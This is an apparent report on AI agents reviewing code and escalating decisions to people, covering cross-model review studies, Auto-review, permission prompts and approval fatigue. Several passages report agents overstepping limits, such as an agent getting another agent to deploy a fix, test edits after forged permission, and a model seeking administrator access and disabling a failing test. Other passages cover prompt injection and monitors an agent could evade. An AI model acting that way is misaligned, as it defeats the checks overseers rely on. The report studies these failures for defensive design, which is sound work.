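About 70% of each reviewer's findings matched no planted error. Song counts these as false positives, but some may be real errors that Opus introduced by accident, so the actual false-positive rate could be lower.

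In one run, Opus in a new session found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. If their results had been independent, they would have missed about 54 of the same errors. They both missed 65, perhaps partly because some errors are hard for any reviewer to find. Together they found 56.7% of the errors, while two new sessions of Opus found 42.7%.

Using a different model therefore helped, but this may be because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces of work where all of GPT-5.4's sessions succeeded, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52.4% of the errors and the mixed pair found 56.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

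The study is weak evidence in other ways too. Opus found 56, 37 and 29 errors in its three runs, and the main comparison uses the best of them. Song also couldn't check the Opus records against the model's raw output. Most importantly, Opus planted the errors, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model overlooks its own accidental mistakes.

Choosing models from different vendors doesn't guarantee different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same answer, and that more accurate models did so more often. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated relationship, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The study didn't test code review, but its results are a reason not to assume that a team's two best models will catch each other's mistakes.

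A model may also judge its own work too generously. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models wrote patches for real GitHub issues and rated their correctness from 0 to 10. They rated their own patches as more correct than identical patches attributed to other models. Hiding the author's identity from the reviewer takes little effort and might reduce this bias, but it wouldn't help a model catch the kinds of errors it consistently misses. In Song's data, Opus reviewed about equally well in the session that wrote the work and in a new one.

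### Claude and Codex as author and reviewer

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested whether it matters which agent writes and which reviews. They used Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 (run in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool) on 116 medium and hard programming problems with hidden tests. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but couldn't run code. It had to return a complete program, either the original draft or a corrected version.

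| Author | Reviewer | Pass rate before review | Pass rate after review | Failed drafts repaired | Correct drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Codex | Codex | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude | Codex | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |

Codex's review made Claude's work worse, breaking 13 correct solutions and repairing only 3 failures. In one case, Codex replaced a working sorted-list solution with a new design that failed the hidden tests.

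Codex also repaired 21 of its own 33 failures, so it was capable of catching most of those errors. Xiang and colleagues suggest that Codex checks its work less while writing, since it took 38.5 seconds per task, compared with Claude's 86.2. A second look by the same model can catch errors that result from this. The other model did no better than Claude itself on Claude's ten failures, though ten is too few to support a firm conclusion.

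The experiment can't separate the effect of a different model from the effect of a better one. Claude was much stronger on these problems, so it had more errors to fix when it reviewed Codex's work, while Codex had more correct solutions to break when it reviewed Claude's. The fall from 91.4% to 82.8% is barely statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons ($p = 0.046$), and the direct comparison between the two mixed pairs is not significant ($p = 0.14$). The problems were also self-contained, unlike most changes to a large codebase.

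In LeadDev's *Your AI-coding agents might need an org chart* (2026), Xiang says that "you always want a more capable model to review your work". This advice fits the results, but a team that already uses its most capable model to write code can't follow it. A more capable reviewer may also miss the same errors as the model that wrote the code.

### The rights to comment, block and rewrite

Codex could do this damage because it had the right to rewrite. A reviewer with fewer rights would have caused different problems with the same mistaken judgement:

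- **Comment.** A false alarm costs the author some time. If the reviewer misses a fault, another party still has to accept the change.
- **Block.** A false alarm delays a good change but leaves the code intact.
- **Rewrite.** A false alarm can replace working code with faulty code.

The right to approve is separate from all three. It matters most when the reviewer misses a fault, because the reviewer's approval may be the last one needed, as Copilot's can be on GitHub.

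Rewriting also makes the reviewer an author of the change, so another party has to approve the result. In the experiment, no one else checked the reviewer's program before it went to the tests.

If Codex had only been able to block solutions, and had objected to the same 13 correct ones, those solutions would have been delayed but still correct. But Codex might have behaved differently if blocking were its only way to intervene. Xiang and colleagues think that requiring a complete program encouraged unnecessary rewrites. They suggest first asking the reviewer whether to intervene at all, but they didn't test this.

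False alarms are also a drawback of letting an AI reviewer block changes. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models frequently judged correct code as failing its requirements. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. A rejected suggestion isn't necessarily wrong, so these figures don't measure the false-alarm rate. The adopted AI suggestions were associated with larger increases in code size and complexity than the adopted human ones, which is another reason to let someone other than the AI reviewer decide whether to apply its suggestions.

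### What agents and people each miss

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested review agents on past bugs from real projects. Each of its 1,000 public tasks contains a change with one known bug. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, and people had found the other half later. An agent succeeded if the bug was among its five most important findings.

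The best model, Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs. It found 79.6% of those that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those that had got past review. It therefore adds a good deal to human review, but it missed about a fifth of the bugs people caught.

The paper reports that humans alone catch 50% of the bugs and that humans and the best agent together catch 82.1%. These figures depend on how the researchers built the benchmark, and neither is a measured detection rate for human reviewers. Humans get 50% because half the tasks are bugs that a human reviewer caught, and the combined figure is the average of 100% for that half and 64.2% for the other. The benchmark also leaves out bugs that nobody ever found.

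The combined figure also assumes that people review as well with an agent's help as without it. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI reviews drew expert developers towards minor issues. The developers found more minor issues but no more serious ones, and saved no time.

Agents did up to 25.5% worse on 800 tasks from two private codebases at a large company than on tasks from public projects. In the private code, 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines alone, compared with 46.1% in the public projects. Agents also had more trouble with large changes and with changes meant to fix an earlier bug. People were better than agents at catching problems that would make code hard to maintain, but worse at catching severe bugs.

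Some agents missed bugs because they trusted a misleading description or code comment. If an implementer misunderstands the task and describes its change accordingly, a reviewer that relies on the description may repeat the misunderstanding. A reviewer that works from the original issue and runs the code is more likely to notice the error, but Opus 5 ran code in only 9.7% of its turns.

The benchmark measures only whether agents find a known bug. Opus 5 reported about six findings per review, and Yang and colleagues don't say how many of those beyond the known bug were false alarms. The code changes in the benchmark date from 2015 to 2026, so many predate coding agents, and the results don't show how well an agent catches another agent's mistakes.

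Agents did far worse at reviewing the instruction files that tell coding agents how to behave. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) collected 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised in 446 pull requests to such files. Given the same changes and the whole repository, three AI reviewers reproduced between 1.3% and 3.9% of the concerns. The scoring was strict, because raising a different but reasonable concern did not count. Still, when people and AI reviewers both examined an AI-written file, the people caught something the AI missed in 109 of 139 cases.

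The likely reason is that instruction files have no tests or correct output to check them against. AI reviewers commented more on formatting and broken references, while people noticed missing or outdated rules. This is another reason to require human approval for these files, even if a team lets agents approve ordinary code.

None of these studies tests the same model, a different model and a person as reviewers of the same changes. Together they support using a second model as an additional reviewer, but they don't show how much of a human reviewer's work it can replace.

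### How Anthropic uses review agents

Anthropic requires human approval throughout some codebases but lets agents approve changes to lower-risk code. According to Clinton, the company logs each automated approval with the reasons for it, and people check a sample weighted towards riskier changes. New AI reviewers begin in a "shadow mode" in which they only post comments for a human to approve. Staff also try to get malicious changes past them. This is a useful test, but Clinton gives no results.

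Two members of the Claude Code team described a similar division in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). A human code owner must approve changes to the most critical parts, such as the system prompt. Claude fully reviews an increasing share of changes to the product's outer layers.

The team started with human review of everything and, over more than six months, removed it for files where the AI reviewer was "catching 100% of the issues". But an issue that both the person and the AI missed wouldn't have lowered that figure. Once people stop reviewing those files, the team also loses its main comparison for the AI's reviews. It then depends on incidents to find out what the AI missed, and it adds the changes that caused them to its tests.

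Clinton estimates that Anthropic's current automated reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and missed the rest. These bugs had already got past earlier checks, so they were probably harder to catch than average.

He also says that Anthropic's specialised review agents "do not share biases and blindspots". He offers no measurements, and the claim is doubtful if the agents run on the same model. Assigning one agent to security and another to performance may catch problems that an agent with a single broad prompt would miss, but it can't give the model knowledge it lacks.

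After a model upgrade, an incident-response agent that wasn't allowed to deploy fixes messaged another Claude agent on Slack and asked it to push one. A human review gate stopped the resulting change.

### How Cloudflare uses review agents

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a reviewer that can approve or block changes. Up to seven specialised agents examine a change, and a coordinator removes duplicate findings and those it considers false. The coordinator approves the change if it finds nothing worse than a few warnings that pose no production risk. It withdraws an earlier approval if several warnings form a risky pattern, and it blocks the merge for any critical fault. According to another Cloudflare post, the reviewer can also withhold approval or block a merge if a change breaks a mandatory engineering rule.

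The system is designed to favour approval. From 10 March to 9 April 2026 it reviewed 48,095 merge requests, at an average cost of $1.19 per review. A human reviewer can override it by commenting "break glass", and reviewers did so 288 times, on 0.6% of merge requests.

That rate could be low even if the reviewer is often wrong. A reviewer that approves too easily would produce few overrides. It is also easier for a developer to reply "won't fix" or "acknowledged" to an unwelcome finding than to use an override, and the system treats the finding as resolved after either reply. The published rule makes no exception for critical findings. Developers can therefore overrule the reviewer on their own changes, which separation of duties should prevent. It would be safer to accept such a reply only from someone who didn't write the change.

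The number of agents depends on the size of the change and the paths of the files it touches. A change of ten lines or fewer usually gets one general reviewer and the coordinator, unless it touches files whose paths look security-related. A short but dangerous edit to a file with an ordinary-looking path would therefore get the lightest review.

Cloudflare says the system doesn't yet replace human review, because it struggles with architecture, effects on other systems and subtle timing bugs. The company doesn't say whether a person must also approve every change. It also publishes no count of missed faults or false alarms, so its figures show that such a reviewer can run at scale but not how safe it is.

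### Monperrus's case for replacing human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents should take over most code review. He makes three main claims. First, agents can serve every purpose of review, including finding defects and spreading knowledge, at lower cost. Second, requiring people to review agents' code creates a bottleneck, and the reviewers soon start approving changes automatically. Third, as agents improve, human reviewers find too few additional problems to justify the delay. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code.

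Monperrus's argument about improving agents has some support. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, missed 40.9% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, while Opus 5 missed 20.4% in July. If that continues, human reviewers will soon catch few bugs of this kind that agents miss. But Monperrus says the cost of human review already exceeds its benefit, and he doesn't measure either. Review also involves more than finding bugs, as the results on instruction files show.

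The claim about automatic approval is plausible but poorly supported. The source he cites for it dates from 2015, before coding agents existed. A Bashi AI engineer said that re-approving unchanged edits took almost no effort, but reviewing new code is much harder. If people do approve agents' code without reading it, a team could also respond by sending them only the riskier changes.

He also calls agent reviews "deterministic", which the evidence contradicts. In Song's three runs, Opus found between 29 and 56 of the same 150 errors, so a team can't assume that a second review of the same change would give the same answer.

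Monperrus recognises that an author and a reviewer from the same model family may share blind spots. He proposes specialised security models, and several agents that must all agree before a change is approved. Song's results suggest that different models would help somewhat. But requiring agreement also multiplies false alarms. If three reviewers each wrongly object to 10% of good changes, and do so independently, they will together hold up

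$$1 - 0.9^3 \approx 27\%$$

of them. Somebody then has to decide which objections to ignore.

Agreement between agents protects least against prompt injection, because one hidden instruction in the change could mislead every reviewer. Monperrus accepts that human reviewers don't face this danger and that nobody has fully solved it.

Open-source projects have already moved some way towards his proposal. In data from Duma and colleagues, most of the agent-written pull requests that received any review were reviewed only by agents.

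His proposal is also close to what Anthropic does, since both bring in people for risky changes. Deciding which changes are risky is harder. Monperrus would involve a person when an agent reports uncertainty or when a change crosses a set threshold. But a reviewing agent that shares a blind spot with the agent that wrote the code has no reason to report uncertainty, so a team can't rely on such reports. A threshold based on which files changed or what the code can access avoids this weakness, because ordinary software can apply it whatever the reviewer concludes.

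## When an agent must hand a decision to a human

A team that lets agents review most changes must still choose which decisions go to people. Escalation means stopping an action and passing the decision to a human or a higher authority. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), the agent stays suspended until that authority answers. Escalation improves safety only if the person who answers judges the action better than the agent would have.

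### What triggers an escalation

Teams can use several kinds of trigger, and each has a characteristic gap:

| Trigger | Example on the billing team | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Type of action | Deleting customer records | A routine-looking script that deletes them |
| Risk tier | A change rated high-risk because it affects payments | A dangerous change with a low rating |
| Files touched | An edit to the login code | A dangerous edit to an unlisted file |
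| Failed checks | The same test failing three times | A fault that no test covers |
| Disagreement between agents | The reviewer rejecting a change that the implementer defends | A mistake that both agents make |
| Action outside the sandbox | A request to an unknown server | Harmful code written inside the sandbox |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines several triggers in one rule. For an action $a$ with an estimated chance of success $p$,

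$$\text{escalate} \iff p < \tau \ \lor\ a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{irreversible}} \ \lor\ \text{cost} > B$$

where $\tau$ is the lowest acceptable chance of success and $B$ is the most the agent may spend without asking. Software can check the list of irreversible actions and the budget. The estimate $p$ may come from the agent itself, and an overconfident agent will set it too high to trigger anything.

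*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform where the file location and type of action determine when an agent must ask the user. By default, agents can edit files in the user's workflow and data directories without asking. They must ask before writing anywhere else in the home directory, because editing their own configuration could change their permissions. They also need confirmation to submit a workflow, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands.

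Triggers like these don't match the reasons people most often give for stepping in. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 65% reported intervening because an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% because it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% reported intervening over a risky or destructive command. A misunderstanding can produce edits that stay in scope and pass every test, so software may not detect it. Of the developers surveyed, 57% wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, but an agent can only do this if it notices the ambiguity.

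### One request from trigger to answer

Suppose Priya's implementer has written a database migration that adds a tax number to every customer record. Tom has approved the change and it has merged. At 18:30 his release agent tries to deploy it. Migrations are on the restricted list, so the deployment software stops the action and prompts Tom for a decision.

It shouldn't ask Priya, because she directs the agent that wrote the change. Permission prompts in coding tools normally go to whoever is running the session, so a team that wants someone else to decide has to set up that routing itself.

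*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes how software can handle the wait for human approval. The software saves the exact action, including its parameters, and tells the release agent that approval is pending. The agent can work on something else in the meantime. If Tom approves, the software runs the saved action, so the agent can't change it between the request and the answer. If he refuses, the agent receives his reason.

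Tom also needs enough information to decide. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that each request name who owns the decision, what is at stake, the evidence, the options, and what will restart the work. For the migration, Tom would need to know which tables it changes, which revision passed the tests, and whether the team can reverse it. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) adds that the request should first show the software's reason for stopping, followed by anything the agent wrote. Each request should also have its own identifier, so that a late tap on one request can't approve another.

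The person asked to approve an agent's request may not answer. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* compares three ways to handle this. The software can deny the request after a set time, which keeps work moving but makes the decision for the person. It can wait indefinitely, which leaves the decision to the person but may stall the work. Or it can wait and send one reminder. In *AutoSwarm* (2026), a design for groups of agents, the system sends an unanswered question to the requesting agent's superior and never treats the missing answer as acceptance.

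None of these designs counts silence as approval. For a production migration, it seems best to hold the request and contact a named backup reviewer. Without a backup, agents may find a way around the review, as they did in the experiment with an absent reviewer.

Another problem is that the facts behind a request can change while it waits for approval. If someone deploys another migration overnight, Tom's approval at 08:00 might apply to a database that no longer matches the one in the request. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) tested this with competing transactions. Rechecking the facts before acting prevented outdated approvals from taking effect, but every pending approval became invalid because a competitor had acted first. Reserving the affected resource kept the approvals valid but blocked conflicting work. The billing team could hold other migrations until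 Tom answers and let unrelated deployments continue.

### Auto-review, an agent that answers in the user's place

OpenAI's Codex works in a sandbox that limits where it can write and whether it can use the network. In manual mode, the user has to approve each action that goes beyond these limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode in which a separate Codex agent decides whether to approve them.

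The reviewing agent sees a shortened transcript of the session and the exact request, but not the first agent's hidden reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, a denial includes a reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result by a workaround. Codex must then find a safer method or ask the user. The software ends the current turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. A user can override a denial for one retry of the exact action, but the reviewer also reviews the retry and can deny it again.

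Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to Auto-review | 720 |
| Auto-review approved | 713 |
| Auto-review denied | 7 |
| Codex continued by a safer route after a denial | 4 |
| Codex stopped and asked the user after a denial | 3 |

In manual mode, all 720 requests would have interrupted a user. Three of them did here, or one in 240. OpenAI reports that sessions in general stop for a human about 200 times less often than they would under manual approval.

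OpenAI also tested the reviewer on dangerous actions, many of them synthetic because its ordinary traffic contains few. The reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in which an overeager agent would have transferred data, weakened security or done something irreversible. It denied 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection in three attack categories. Including deletions and data tampering lowered that figure to 90.2%, although Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses too minor to block. On a set of hard monitoring cases, the reviewer rejected at least one action in 96.1% of sequences.

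These are the developer's own results, and they don't show how many of the 713 approvals a careful person would have refused. In a separate usability test, the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had already approved. It therefore rarely blocks what users would allow, but users may have approved some of those requests without reading them.

Trajectory Labs, an outside company, also tested Auto-review. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, commissioned the test and reported the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The testers ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 5.83% of attempts with Auto-review and 19.03% with Codex's unrestricted mode. The rates might differ for attacks designed against OpenAI's models, since the testers had optimised these attacks against a Claude model. OpenAI has also updated Auto-review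 since the test.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review isn't a security guarantee and doesn't protect against an agent that deliberately hides its intent. Such an agent could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, where nothing triggers a review. If Codex puts a fault into the billing code without leaving the sandbox, only the merge gate can stop the fault.

### Whether agents ask when they should

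A sandbox makes the agent ask a human, but in other cases the agent chooses whether to escalate. *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) tested that choice with seven software repair tasks. Each had a real bug and a test that no correct fix could pass. The agents could read and edit the code but had instructions not to touch the test. At each turn, they could continue, use a tool, ask for clarification, escalate to a human, defer, refuse or stop.

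Zhang varied what the agents knew. In some runs, a message reported that another agent had edited the test, with or without being punished. In others, a forged message claimed that a human had authorised the edit. The strict instructions told agents that the test was out of scope, while the benchmark's original wording also told them to stop if a test was flawed. Added up across these conditions, and across two sets of tools for the strict instructions, Zhang's counts are:

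| Model | Escalated under strict instructions | Escalated under benchmark wording | Edited the test, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53 of 53 | 6 of 28 | 0 of 81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23 of 37 | 0 of 17 | 1 of 54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 of 53 | 0 of 14 | 2 of 67 |

The agents almost always left the test alone, but they varied widely in whether they told anyone about the problem. The wording of the instructions also had a large effect. In the middle column, the benchmark's instructions were to stop, and Fable usually did, so its low rate there is not disobedience. A team that wants an agent to both stop and report the problem should ask for both.

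All three edits followed the forged permission. Sol had a full command line in both of its cases. It escalated in none of its 14 strict runs with the forged message, while Fable escalated in all 13 of its equivalent runs. Asking a human would have exposed the forgery. An agent therefore shouldn't accept permission from text in its task, and the answer to an escalation should arrive through a channel that other agents and outsiders can't write to.

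The experiment is small, with at most seven valid runs of each model in each condition. Zhang also told the agents at the start that the test contradicted the task, so the results do not show whether agents would recognise such a conflict on their own.

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied recognition in a much larger experiment. They introduced faults, such as a read-only disk or a missing software package, into 102 repair tasks. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had enough evidence by its fifth step to conclude that only someone with higher privileges could make the source folder writable. It kept retrying, tried to gain administrator access, disabled the failing test, and stopped only when its budget ran out.

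Across eight models, agents found enough evidence in 98.6% of the runs where only outside help could fix the fault. They reached that point after about 7.5 steps on average, yet about a third of the runs continued to the limit of 80. Chen and colleagues then gave the agents a tool for handing the problem to a human, along with instructions for using it:

| Runs that needed outside help | Without the tool | With the tool |
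|---|---|---|
| Reached the step limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Made an unsafe request after finding enough evidence | 3.89% | 0.68% |

Unsafe requests included guessing administrator passwords and removing tests. Agents could finish honestly without the tool by marking their work as unverified, so the improvement probably came from making a request for help a normal way to end a task. The experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of its instructions.

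Some models rarely used the tool for requesting help. Qwen3-Coder-30B used it in only 19.7% of these runs. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues added a program that reminded the same model of the evidence it had collected, and its escalation rate rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. The tool also caused a few agents to give up too soon. Ten runs ended with a request for help and no fix, although the fault would have cleared on another attempt.

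Another language model judged that 74.1% of the requests gave a person enough information to act. Most of the other requests identified the fault correctly but left out what the agent had already changed or tested.

### How carefully people answer

Wu and colleagues' survey suggests that developers who carefully review generated code don't necessarily give agents' actions the same scrutiny. Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Of the other 97 developers, 65 (67%) did so, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

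The rate varied by action, from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to say they often approved some actions without close review (70%, compared with 43% of the rest). Developers who looked at the changed lines were more careful about several risky kinds of action, perhaps because those lines gave them something concrete to check.

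The answers are self-reported and come from volunteers, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. Approving a familiar command at a glance can also be reasonable. The survey suggests that reviewing code and approving actions are separate habits, but it is weaker evidence that 61% of careful reviewers approve actions carelessly.

Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each tester's session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the model that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

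The testers stopped only six commands that the model let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. But the testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, and they might have been more careful with a live database. Anthropic also sells the product that did better, and it doesn't report how many harmless commands the model blocked in this experiment.

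Some of the difference between commands and plans may come from what the prompt shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approving `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever the script contains, which the prompt doesn't show. Users can more easily compare a plan with what they wanted, though they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

Accounts from Bashi AI describe a more considered kind of approval. Manji asked the company's two engineers whether they read and understood every changed line in agent-built pull requests. One answered 3 out of 5 and said they usually read "a good part of the diff, but not every line", while the other answered 4. The first engineer has agents read the change, run the tests and draft the review, then checks their findings and decides whether to approve.

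That engineer's reviews were most useful when they compared the code with real data or repeated a test. On one pull request, a test that had passed on the server failed in three of five runs on the engineer's computer, and a fix went in before the merge. The other engineer also found review most useful when it tested a change against something outside the changed lines, such as boundary values.

The first engineer also gave the two conditional approvals described earlier. Both changes merged without the requested fix, and the engineer later opened a separate pull request to make that fix for one of them. Two people's accounts can't establish how often review catches faults, but they show why Manji wants teams to state what an approval means. At Bashi AI, the first engineer's approval meant that a person had checked the agents' findings and accepted the change, not that they had read every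 line.

### When an interruption is worth its cost

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) gives a way to compare the cost of asking with its benefit. It considers a junior agent that can pass work to a senior one, but the same reasoning applies to a person. Let $b$ be the chance that the agent is right, $q$ the chance that the outcome is right if it asks, $L$ the cost of an error and $\gamma$ the cost of asking. Ignoring the cost of the agent's remaining work, asking is worthwhile when

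$$\gamma + (1-q)L < (1-b)L, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad (q-b)L > \gamma$$

Suppose the release agent is right 95% of the time, Tom's review would raise this to 99%, and each request takes him 15 minutes. If a bad migration takes 40 hours to repair, asking saves an expected 1.6 hours of repairs, so it is worthwhile. If the repair would take only two hours, asking saves about five minutes, which is less than Tom spends on the request. If Tom approves everything without looking, $q$ equals $b$ and asking has no benefit, however serious the error.

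The number of requests affects $q$ as well as the total cost. In Anthropic's experiment, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this kind of fatigue and finds that safety is highest when the agent escalates only some actions.

Too many prompts can also lead people to remove the check. OpenAI found a sizable minority of its internal users letting Codex run any command that begins with "python", which lets it do almost anything. Anthropic reports that 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version have similar rules. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a tool shouldn't treat them as permission to stop asking.

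A better way to reduce prompts is to let agents do safe work freely inside a narrow sandbox and have an automated reviewer handle routine requests to leave it. People can then concentrate on decisions where an error could do serious harm, such as production migrations and changes to the merge gate. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production. Its experiment doesn't show how well they would review them, because participants saw a stream of mostly routine prompts.

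A team can test whether its reviewers catch bad proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests occasionally sending them one that is wrong but harmless, and blocking it from taking effect even if they approve it. The billing team could send Tom a request to deploy a revision that had failed its tests. If he regularly approves such requests, the release agent is in practice deploying on its own authority.
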